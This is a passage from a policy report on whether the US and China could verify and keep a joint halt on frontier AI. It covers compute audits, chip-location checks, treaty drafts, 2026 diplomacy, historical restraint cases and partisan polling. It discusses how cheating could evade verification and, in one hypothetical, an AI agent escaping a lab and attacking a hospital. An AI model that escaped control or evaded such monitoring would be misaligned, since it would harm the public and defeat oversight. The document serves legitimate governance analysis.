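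One solution is for the operator to keep records of all the work its chips do. Inspectors would choose some records at random and repeat the calculations on chips they trusted. If 1% of the records were false, checking 100 would miss all the false ones 37% of the time, but checking 500 would miss them all less than 1% of the time. Inspectors would also compare the total recorded work with what the chips could have done, to detect any work the operator had left out. To protect trade secrets, the repeated calculations could run in a sealed room, on computers that both governments had examined.

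Satellites can find undeclared data centers by their cooling equipment, electrical substations and heat. They are good at spotting a 500-megawatt data center in a field but could easily miss a nine-megawatt one inside a factory that already uses that much electricity. They also can't tell what the chips in any building are computing. Grid records would help, but in China the state controls the grid companies and could alter the records.

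**Checks built into hardware.** A chip can help prove where it is by replying to a signal from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. A chip could also record its activity. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors could later check whether a company's declared training run would have produced that fingerprint.

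Most chips in use today lack such features, and a government that has the chips in its own buildings can try to tamper with them. China might also refuse to install them. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The United States would have just as little reason to trust reports from a Chinese chip. Separate monitoring devices attached to the cables between chips might be more acceptable, because both sides could take one apart before using it.

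A secret project would need engineers, and some of them might expose it. Whistleblowers can reveal work that counting chips would miss, including research on more efficient training. A treaty could promise them rewards and asylum. This would work better in the United States, where AI researchers already criticize their employers in public, than in China, where someone who exposed a state project could face a long prison sentence. Intelligence agencies would have to detect some of what goes unreported.

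These methods are at very different stages. Governments already have satellites, spies and customs records, and they could assemble a rough chip register from sales records within months. On-site inspections mainly require permission and trained staff. Secure chips and methods for checking workloads are the least ready. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks that variously use chips, separate devices and people, but they add that much of the technology still has to be built or tested against determined attack. A halt that began next year would have to manage without most of it. Governments could instead switch off the largest clusters entirely, a crude measure that is easy to confirm from power use but would also shut down products people rely on.

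Verification can be imperfect as long as it finds cheating early enough for the other side to respond. If a secret project needs a year and the other government discovers it after four months, that government has eight months to protest, impose sanctions or restart its own program. That margin would shrink if a small number of chips became enough to make rapid progress, which is another reason to prefer an early agreement.

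### What a treaty might contain

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and other MIRI researchers published one of the most detailed draft agreements, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. The threshold for the ban is a tenth of the one in the Sanders-Casar bill and roughly a twentieth of the computation OpenAI probably used to train GPT-4, released in 2023.

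Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so someone with an unmonitored cluster would make slow progress. The members would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, which would require monitoring scientists as well as chips.

Enforcement is the most controversial part. The coalition would start with measures such as sanctions against a country that refused to stop, but could eventually sabotage or attack its AI facilities. Using force is consistent with the belief that superintelligence threatens everyone, but it could also start a war between nuclear powers if someone misread a satellite photograph. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that even without a treaty, a government that saw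 its rival about to dominate AI would be inclined to sabotage the rival's project. A treaty with inspections would give that government a better way to check whether its fears were correct.

The United States could join a formal treaty only if two-thirds of the senators voting agreed.

### The Security Council meeting

On September 23, 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI had become a threat to global security. None of the three appears to have asked for a halt. According to Roytburg, Amodei wanted governments to start with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's promises, and later a global alert system. Altman asked for incident reports that governments could share quickly.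 He added that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

Clément Delangue of Hugging Face disagreed about the greatest danger, telling the council that he worried more about a few companies and countries controlling AI than about powerful AI itself. During the attack on his company in the summer, safeguards on closed American models stopped his staff from using them for defense, so they turned to an open Chinese model. His experience suggests that a treaty that removed open models could leave some victims without tools to defend themselves.

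Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On September 24, a few hours before he received Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. The Security Council could not have overruled him, because the United States and China can both veto its resolutions.

### The Washington summit

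Trump's officials were meanwhile negotiating about AI with China. Bessent had met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York earlier in the week and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade talks. Diplomats from the Biden administration had already met Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but no regular series of meetings followed.

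At the end of the summit, on September 25, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about systems that would greatly exceed human ability. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but China's account kept "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, a September 2026 article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both texts. The next exchange would take place "by November" according to Washington and "in November" according to Beijing.

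Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what it would tell the other. This is a serious gap. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese hospital, a prompt call could prevent Beijing from mistaking the incident for an attack by the US government, but the call would be of little use if the two sides first spent days arguing about definitions.

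The incident channel between the United States and China would not limit what anyone builds, and American officials did not want it to. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." China's foreign ministry, by contrast, said three days after the summit that it wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, though it was willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

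### Whether the dialogue met in November

Bessent told an audience in New York on November 10 that Trump's next meeting with Xi, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. A week later, the talks had not yet taken place, and neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

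Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19, soon after the new chip restrictions. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks, and Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy. The Chinese account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor a working incident channel. At the wider summit of Pacific countries that day, Trump again opposed global AI regulation.

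As of early December, neither government seems to have announced that the dialogue held its November session. Officials may have met privately, or they may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Either way, the public has not seen an agenda, a list of participants or any results.

One new commitment came out of Shenzhen, according to the US account. Bessent said on November 20 that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved. The Chinese account doesn't mention this agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. The agreement extends a November 2024 promise by Xi and Joe Biden that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear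 weapons. But both promises concern how armies use AI, so a country could keep them without slowing its training of models.

### Refusing a halt and being unable to keep one

The record of these months mostly shows that Trump doesn't want a joint halt, not that one is impossible. The talks didn't break down because inspectors couldn't count chips or because China refused to open its data centers. As far as public accounts show, nobody at the summits asked China to open them.

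China's willingness is harder to judge. Xi risks little by calling for coordination while Trump is refusing new rules, and he has not publicly offered to stop a training run or admit an inspector. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together." She may well be right about the present leaders. The best test of China's willingness would be an American offer, for example that each country let the other's inspectors count the chips in one large data center. A refusal would support people who say Beijing can't be trusted with a treaty, while acceptance would provide the first real evidence about how well inspection works.

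Trump's main reason for refusing a halt is that the United States is ahead, which is also a weaker argument against a joint halt than against a unilateral one. If both countries stopped all new frontier training, America would keep its lead. It would lose that lead under a limit that let Chinese developers catch up to a fixed level, so American negotiators would care a great deal about the wording. Amodei's support for a global pause that includes China is consistent with this. China might object to a freeze that left it permanently behind, and would probably want chips or access to American models in return.

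The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, though the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. A serious accident or a new president could change either government's position within weeks, but the verification tools would still take years to finish. Governments that do not intend to halt today could therefore pay for that work now, which would also help them enforce their existing export controls.

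## What past restraints on technology show

Governments and scientists have held back technologies before, with mixed results. Eight well-known attempts concern weapons, profitable industries and biological research. They can be compared by how much money or military advantage was at stake, whether outsiders could see a breach, whether people had a substitute, who enforced the rule, and how long it lasted.

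### Weapons that rivals wanted

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government a monopoly on nuclear technology. Private companies could not own the material for a bomb or a reactor. As the essay *Restricting dangerous research* explains, the act also made weapons information secret from the moment anyone created it, inside or outside government. The law worked at home, where companies could not own reactors until Congress allowed it in 1954. But it couldn't bind other countries. The Soviet Union, which had spies inside the wartime bomb project, tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain followed in 1952.

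The United States had also tried diplomacy with the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted American disarmament first and rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites an analysis according to which the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. China could object to a freeze on frontier AI for the same reason.

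The 1946 act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, Slotkin's model for an AI committee. It had nine members from each chamber, with no more than five of the nine from one party. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, it had exclusive jurisdiction over nuclear bills and was the only permanent joint committee in modern times with the authority to legislate. Power Magazine reports that from 1951 it could also veto actions by the White House and the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge. Congress could not give a new committee that power, because the Supreme Court ruled against such vetoes in 1983.

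The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy lasted until 1977, so it is a good precedent for the two parties overseeing a dangerous technology together, but not for a halt, since the American nuclear stockpile grew from about nine bombs in 1946 to more than 31,000 in 1967. The Atomic Energy Commission also learned to use the committee as protection against the White House, and an AI committee could become just as close to the agency it oversees.

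The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was less ambitious and held better. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, where other countries could detect the flash or the fallout. They left out underground tests, which are harder to tell from earthquakes, because they couldn't agree on inspections. The United States had wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union had offered three. The United States then tested about 700 more devices underground. France and China never signed, and they kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race.

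In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) present a model in which inspectors must see enough to detect cheating but not so much that they learn how to win a war. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the two sides can't reach a deal. Most Cold War agreements therefore covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own, with satellites and spies. Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors because he thought the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him. A government might likewise refuse to open a data center to inspectors if it also did military work.

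The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly kept a weapons program for two more decades. The Soviet organization Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites, working on anthrax, smallpox and plague. In 1979, an anthrax leak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials were suspicious but had no right to inspect the site. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program existed.

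The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. The Soviet Union still wanted biological weapons and kept them.

### Industries that were making money

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful environmental treaty. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. Countries have since phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*. Chemical companies could sell replacements, so they had less reason to resist. Members restricted trade with countries outside the treaty, and rich members helped poorer ones pay for the change. Breaches also leave evidence in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others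 soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

China's ban on for-profit school tutoring was purely domestic. In July 2021, the government forbade companies to teach children core school subjects for profit and stopped them from raising money on the stock market. The industry was worth roughly $100 billion a year. By early 2022, the education ministry was reporting fewer than 10,000 tutoring centers, down from about 124,000.

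Chinese parents had been competing with one another, each paying for tutoring partly because others did. The tutoring ban did not remove that pressure. Many families who could afford it hired tutors privately, often at higher prices, and by 2024 officials were enforcing the rules less strictly. Even so, Beijing had closed most of a very profitable industry within months. This is good evidence that China could stop its AI companies, but much weaker evidence that it would want to, because tutoring gave China no advantage over other countries.

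### Research that scientists put on hold

In July 1974, a group of American biologists asked colleagues worldwide to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause lasted about seven months, until scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on safety precautions that matched the risk of each experiment. Most researchers seem to have respected the pause, but *Restricting dangerous research* notes that Soviet scientists continued such experiments. US funding rules replaced the voluntary precautions in 1976, and officials relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

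Virus researchers voluntarily paused their work in January 2012, after experiments testing whether H5N1 bird flu could spread between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days but stopped for a year. In October 2014, the US government paused federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and officials later exempted about ten. It ended in December 2017, when a new review process was ready. Laboratories with private or foreign funding could have continued during the funding pause.

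Restrictions on human cloning and heritable gene editing have lasted much longer. Nobody is known to have cloned a person in the three decades since Dolly the sheep was born. Dozens of countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, and since late 2015 Congress has prevented American regulators from considering a clinical trial. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

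Most people give up very little under these restrictions. Couples who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can usually screen embryos instead, and few people want a clone. The restrictions may yet face a more serious test, because in 2025 the American company Preventive raised about $30 million to research embryo editing.

Both pauses on virus research and the one on recombinant DNA ended once new precautions or reviews were ready, which is some evidence against the fear that a temporary AI halt would become permanent. However, one of them lasted six times as long as planned. Strict licensing has been harder to undo. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how societies respond to powerful technologies, points out in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that someone in 1978 would have been surprised to hear that the United States would build no new nuclear power plants until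 2023. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* suggests that such delays happen partly because people blame regulators for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for refusing something useful. Officials in a new AI department would have the same incentive to refuse.

### The eight cases side by side

| Case | At stake | Could outsiders see a breach? | Substitute | Enforcement | Duration |
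|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Decisive military advantage | Abroad, often only after a test | None | US government | Monopoly eased in 1954; secrecy rules remain |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Military advantage | Yes, from abroad | Underground tests | Threat that rivals would resume | Still in force |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Military advantage, but uncertain | Rarely | Nuclear weapons, for some | Almost none | Still in force; Soviet breach lasted about 20 years |
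| Recombinant DNA pause and Asilomar, 1974–75 | Scientific credit, later money | Mostly through publications | Safer experiments | Other scientists, then funders | Seven months, then safety rules |
| Human cloning and heritable editing, since the 1990s | Limited money so far | Usually only after a birth | Embryo screening | National laws and regulators | About 30 years, with a known breach in 2018 |
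| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Large industrial profits | Yes, in the atmosphere | Other chemicals | Trade restrictions | Still in force |
| US virus funding pause, 2014–17 | Scientific credit and health research | Yes, for federal grants | Safer experiments, other funders | US government | Three years and two months |
| Chinese tutoring ban, 2021 | About $100 billion a year | Companies yes, home lessons no | Private tutors | Chinese government | Still in force, less strictly since about 2024 |

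The most durable restraints left people another way to get much of what they wanted. The Montreal Protocol is the only one of the eight that nearly eliminated a valuable product worldwide. Substitutes were available, violations could be detected, and violators faced real penalties. Profit alone did not defeat the Montreal Protocol or the tutoring ban, but military advantage was harder to overcome. The nuclear rivals accepted a limit that let them keep testing underground, and the Soviet Union broke the biological weapons treaty in a way almost nobody could prove.

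### How often restraint works

Famous cases can't show how often restraint succeeds, because people remember them for being unusual. The results of larger studies depend heavily on how the researchers chose their cases.

The most systematic study is Poirier and Hoffman's review of treaties, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. It found that only trade and finance treaties had measurable effects of the kind their signatories intended. Treaties on security, the environment and human rights generally did not. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Rules on transparency and oversight made no measurable difference, which is a reason to doubt that an incident channel between Washington and Beijing would restrain either government.

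According to Democracy Without Borders, the researchers searched 11 databases and found 224 statistical evaluations among 24,096 records. That is far better than choosing examples from memory. But they included only treaties among more than two countries, which leaves out many of the main US-Soviet agreements. They also had to leave out any treaty that nobody had evaluated statistically.

Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or fewer than one a year. The count includes terms that winners imposed on defeated countries, but not failed negotiations. Vaynman argues that agreements become more likely when political change in one country makes its rival less sure what to expect. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles after Ronald Reagan's party lost the Senate and while Mikhail Gorbachev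 was changing Soviet policy. If Vaynman is right, the Democrats' victory in November could make Beijing more willing to consider a deal with inspections, even though Trump remains president.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has a preliminary list of about 160 delayed or abandoned technologies, many of which he says need much more study. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some of them, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that countries started or considered. Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because unbuilt weapons leave little trace in history and arms races are hard to forget.

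Often, though, it is unclear whether anyone was tempted. The essay attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who thought gasoline cars were more masculine and better for touring, but weak batteries are at least as good an explanation. The same problem affects AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which found cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching earlier work. It has investigated three of them: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), and vaccine trials that infect volunteers. The benefits forgone may have been worth trillions of dollars, but AI Impacts says it isn't clear who could have captured them. A company has little reason to fight for benefits that would mostly go to other people, whereas AI companies expect to keep a large share of the profits from their models.

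The choice of cases can greatly change the apparent success rate of restraint, as an invented example shows. Suppose people tried to restrain 100 tempting technologies and succeeded with 20, a true success rate of 20%. If a researcher also counts 100 technologies that inventors dropped because nobody wanted them, the rate appears to be 120 out of 200, or 60%. If another researcher leaves those out but, as Maas fears, finds records of only five of the 20 real successes, along with all 80 failures, the rate appears to be 5 out of 85, or about 6%.

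Lists of successful restraint also leave out cases that may be more like AI. Britain tried to keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad, but *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes that the effort did not meaningfully slow the spread. The United States classed encryption as a munition in 1954 and controlled its export for decades. Programmers printed encryption methods in books and on T-shirts, and one, Phil Zimmermann, released a free encryption program on the internet. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000. Both technologies were valuable to businesses, and people could carry the essential knowledge across a border.

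*To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), the study closest to AI in subject, examines AI systems that their developers abandoned. It draws on a survey of practitioners and a search of an incident database for words such as "scrapped" and "halted". This evidence can help explain why a company withdraws a product, but the search could not show how often companies faced similar problems and carried on. Dropping one product is also unlike stopping work on the next generation of models.

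### Which cases are most like frontier AI

In *The Coming Wave*, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman compares AI to general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the printing press, for which he writes that "proliferation is the default." The forum essay *Efficacy of AI Activism* replies that even a short delay could matter if a technology eventually spreads everywhere. It also argues that the comparison should depend on who is developing the technology. Individual tinkerers developed electricity and the telephone, whereas a few very large companies build frontier AI. Those companies are easier to find than tinkerers, but they can also afford a lot of lobbying.

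**Nuclear weapons** are the closest match for the stakes between governments. Both technologies could shift the balance of power, and both depend on a scarce physical input: enriched uranium for bombs and advanced chips for AI. But uranium enrichment has few uses, while the same chips can run a search engine or train a frontier model. A spy can also copy a finished model, but not a bomb. And in 1946 the US government already owned the nuclear industry, while private companies own nearly all of frontier AI. A halt would therefore mean giving up property and profits as well as military advantage.

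The 1963 nuclear test ban is the best precedent for a cap on training compute. It prohibited a specific activity and let both rivals keep the weapons they had. A cap would have a similar weakness, because developers could keep improving their methods below it, as the nuclear powers kept improving their bombs through underground tests. But a large training run releases no fallout for other countries to detect, so governments would need more intrusive checks than the test ban required.

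The tutoring ban is the closest commercial precedent, and it suggests that a determined government can act against investors' wishes. Asilomar and the virus pauses are less helpful here. The scientists had no shareholders to satisfy, and most depended on public grants, whereas Washington could not stop a frontier company by withholding a grant.

None of the eight cases involved rivals giving up a technology that both considered decisive. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which argues for preparing a global halt, acknowledges that there are "no perfect historical analogies".

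Some partial successes in restraining past technologies would not be enough for AI. AI Impacts notes that the risks of most past technologies grew with the amount people built, so two nuclear plants were about twice as risky as one. If a single superintelligence could cause a global catastrophe, a ban that stopped nine out of ten developers would fail. Governments would also have to reject superintelligence before anyone had used it. They did this with human cloning, but they restricted CFCs and nuclear tests only after years of experience.

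Past agreements also took a long time to reach. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests in 1954, nine years before the partial ban. Scientists warned about CFCs in 1974, 13 years before the Montreal Protocol. The tutoring ban and the research pauses took effect much faster, but a single government or a small group of scientists could act without waiting for a treaty.

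## What opinion surveys find among Republicans and Democrats

The United States could also halt its own companies on its own if its two parties agreed to. Polls in 2025 and 2026 found that majorities of both Republicans and Democrats wanted AI regulated, and that smaller majorities thought it was moving too fast. They differed more about China and about how well the government was doing. Support for pauses and bans depended heavily on which alternatives the pollster offered.

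### How worry has changed since 2021

Since 2021, the nonpartisan Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, including independents who lean toward each party, said they were more concerned than excited (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*).

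The parties reached this near-tie from opposite directions. Among Democrats, the share who were more concerned rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, but their share fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025. These trends may have continued, which would make Democrats the more worried party now. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll is consistent with that. It found 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans more concerned than excited, though the institute worded its question and recruited its respondents differently.

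The public as a whole has become a little more worried about AI since 2025. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Gallup (2026) found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good had risen from 31% to 39% in a year, almost back to its 2023 level of 40%.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The poll was taken in late September, after several weeks of public warnings from people inside the AI companies. It found that 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33% worried more about AI agents doing harm on their own, although the case for a halt rests mainly on loss of control.

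### Rules for AI companies

Few Americans oppose AI rules in principle. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 91% said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. Requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" drew 86% support and 9% opposition. Even if every opponent were a Republican, they would make up only about a third of the party.

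Polls that report results by party find similar agreement. In May 2026, a Democratic and a Republican firm polling together for Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether AI regulation should prioritize protecting the public interest or promoting innovation. Among Democrats, 83% chose the public interest, as did 77% of Republicans (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

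The AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between two policies. One would require companies to build in protections against extreme risks, such as AI helping someone make a bioweapon or escaping human control. The other would leave AI unregulated and hold users responsible for anything illegal they did. Voters preferred the required protections by 78% to 8%, with support from 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans. Similar shares of Republicans (66%) and Democrats (64%) supported a formal review before release.

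The institute favors regulation, and it used opt-in panels, whose members volunteer instead of being picked at random. Its main result is still believable, because Quinnipiac, which has no stake in the issue, found even more support for standards. The institute's highest figures deserve more caution. In its survey, 82% of people agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they controlled it. But asking people whether they agree with a statement usually inflates support, because some people tend to agree with anything that sounds reasonable.

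The parties were much further apart on the government's record. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between February 17 and March 20, 2026. In its report, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 77% of Democrats but 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Only 8% of all respondents said it had done too much. A Republican who wants AI standards may hesitate to say that a Republican administration is failing to provide them.

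### What a five-point gap means

The five-point gap on mandatory standards could easily be chance. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 people, including about 339 Republicans, and a different 1,007 would have given slightly different answers. Suppose for simplicity that the sample had 350 people from each party. The standard error, which measures how much a result typically varies by chance, is then, for the gap between the parties:

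√(0.82 × 0.18 / 350 + 0.77 × 0.23 / 350) ≈ 0.030, or 3 percentage points

Pollsters usually report a 95% margin of error, which is 1.96 times the standard error. Here that margin is about six points, which is larger than the five-point gap between the parties, so the poll does not establish that Democrats favor standards more than Republicans do.

The real margin is probably wider because pollsters give some respondents more weight than others to make the sample resemble the population, which adds error. For 1,007 people, the simple formula gives a margin of 3.1 points, but the institute reports 4.2. If weighting widened the margin on the party gap in the same proportion, that margin would be about eight points. Democrats could then be as much as 13 points more supportive than Republicans, or Republicans three points more supportive than Democrats. The sample is too small to support the institute's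 description of the partisan differences as "negligible".

The 24-point gap between the parties in the Annenberg survey is too large to be due to chance. Even if the survey included only 350 people from each party, the margin of error for the gap would be about nine points after allowing for weighting.

### Slower, paused or banned

Between September 24 and 28, 2026, the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. Those who said too fast included 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, though the Republican majority is small enough that the true figure could be slightly under half.

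People who think AI is moving too fast don't necessarily want the government to stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American companies should do, 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. About three-quarters of adults therefore wanted at least a slowdown.

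Polls that offer a pause on its own find far more support for it. In the Future of Life Institute survey of October 2025, nearly two-thirds of adults wanted an immediate pause, and almost three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. The two shares total well over 100%, so many people must have supported both. They apparently wanted restraint but had no firm view on what form it should take.

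In early September 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal Sanders and Casar had just announced, which would pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported it and 25% opposed. Support was 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans. This is the most direct evidence of Republican support for a halt, but it is a single poll by a firm that shares the sponsors' political leanings. Respondents could support or oppose the plan but could not choose a milder option, such as mandatory standards.

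Support for a ban can fall sharply when a poll offers a milder option. In the AI Policy Institute poll, support was 63% when the alternative was no rules, but only 21% when it was mandatory standards. Most people who chose the ban over no rules probably just didn't want AI to go unregulated, and would accept a halt if they had to but prefer something else.

The table lists the questions for which party figures are available, roughly from the mildest restraint to the strongest.

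| What people said they wanted or believed | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Mandatory standards, not an absence of regulation | AI Policy Institute | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| A formal review before release | AI Policy Institute | 64% | 66% | 2 |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow | 76% | 54% | 22 |
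| No AI smarter than humans until companies can control it | AI Policy Institute | 84% | 83% | 1 |
| A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | Common Dreams | 72% | 63% | 9 |
| No local data center, if the alternative is one without AI rules | AI Policy Institute | 63% | 49% | 14 |

Republicans and Democrats agree somewhat less as the proposed measure gets stronger. The gap between them is five points or less on standards and reviews, nine on the Sanders-Casar proposal and 14 on refusing a data center. The institute describes an 11-point gap on export controls as the widest in its study, but the gap on its own data-center question was wider.

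The pattern isn't consistent, though. The parties were only one point apart on a strong restraint, forbidding AI smarter than humans until companies could control it. The difference between a five-point gap in one poll and a nine-point gap in another could also be due to chance. The two widest gaps come from questions about whether things are going well now, which don't propose any restraint.

### When China comes up

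Most voters still choose caution on AI when a pollster mentions China. In December 2025, Fox News pollsters asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully to manage its risks and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports majorities for caution in every group, though Republicans were more likely than Democrats to favor rapid advancement.

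This fits a 2024 AI Policy Institute poll, reported by TIME, which found that voters in both parties doubted that the United States should race China without domestic rules. An older, undated survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, found that 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats preferred policies that limited rapid AI development. The group added that the threat of China leading could "soften support for restrictions", although rapid development still had only minority support.

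"Careful" is an appealing word, and respondents can choose a careful approach while assuming that the United States will stay ahead anyway. None of these polls included the harder question of whether people would still support a pause if China were likely to overtake the United States during it.

Republicans care more than Democrats about the United States staying ahead in AI. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the country to be the world leader in developing AI (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Among Democrats, 29% said it was not too important or not important at all, about twice the Republican share. The gap between age groups was even larger, with 56% of people 65 or older considering American leadership highly important, compared with 26% of those under 30.

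The AP-NORC poll found the same division. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with little difference between the parties. Slightly fewer than half thought competing with China was that important, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), and Republicans were more likely to think so than Democrats. Democrats put more weight on limiting environmental harm.

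The parties also disagree about working with other governments. In the Fox News poll of May 2026, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. The AI Policy Institute found a smaller gap when it asked about coordinating safety standards with allies, which 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans supported. More Republicans (72%) than Democrats (61%) supported export controls. A domestic rule combined with tighter chip controls might therefore attract more Republican voters than a treaty would.

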